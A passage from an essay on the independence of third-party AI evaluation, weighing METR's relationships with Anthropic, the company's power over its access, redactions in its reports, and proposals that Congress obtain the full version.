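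The November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote in September, make it harder to believe that METR would simply protect its friends, because METR publicly questioned Anthropic's wording on an important risk while the company was preparing to sell shares. But friendship can also affect which redactions an evaluator contests, and METR has admitted that its need for good relationships with companies influenced such decisions. A company could reduce this worry by inviting several evaluators with different backers, as OpenAI has begun to do.

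The complaint about authority is stronger. Anthropic can refuse a request, cancel a check or stop inviting METR back. METR noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A law could change this, but more courtesy or more staff would not.

Lawmakers may already have a way to see this particular evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members of Congress should read the full version. Congress would then have to decide how much of it to publish.
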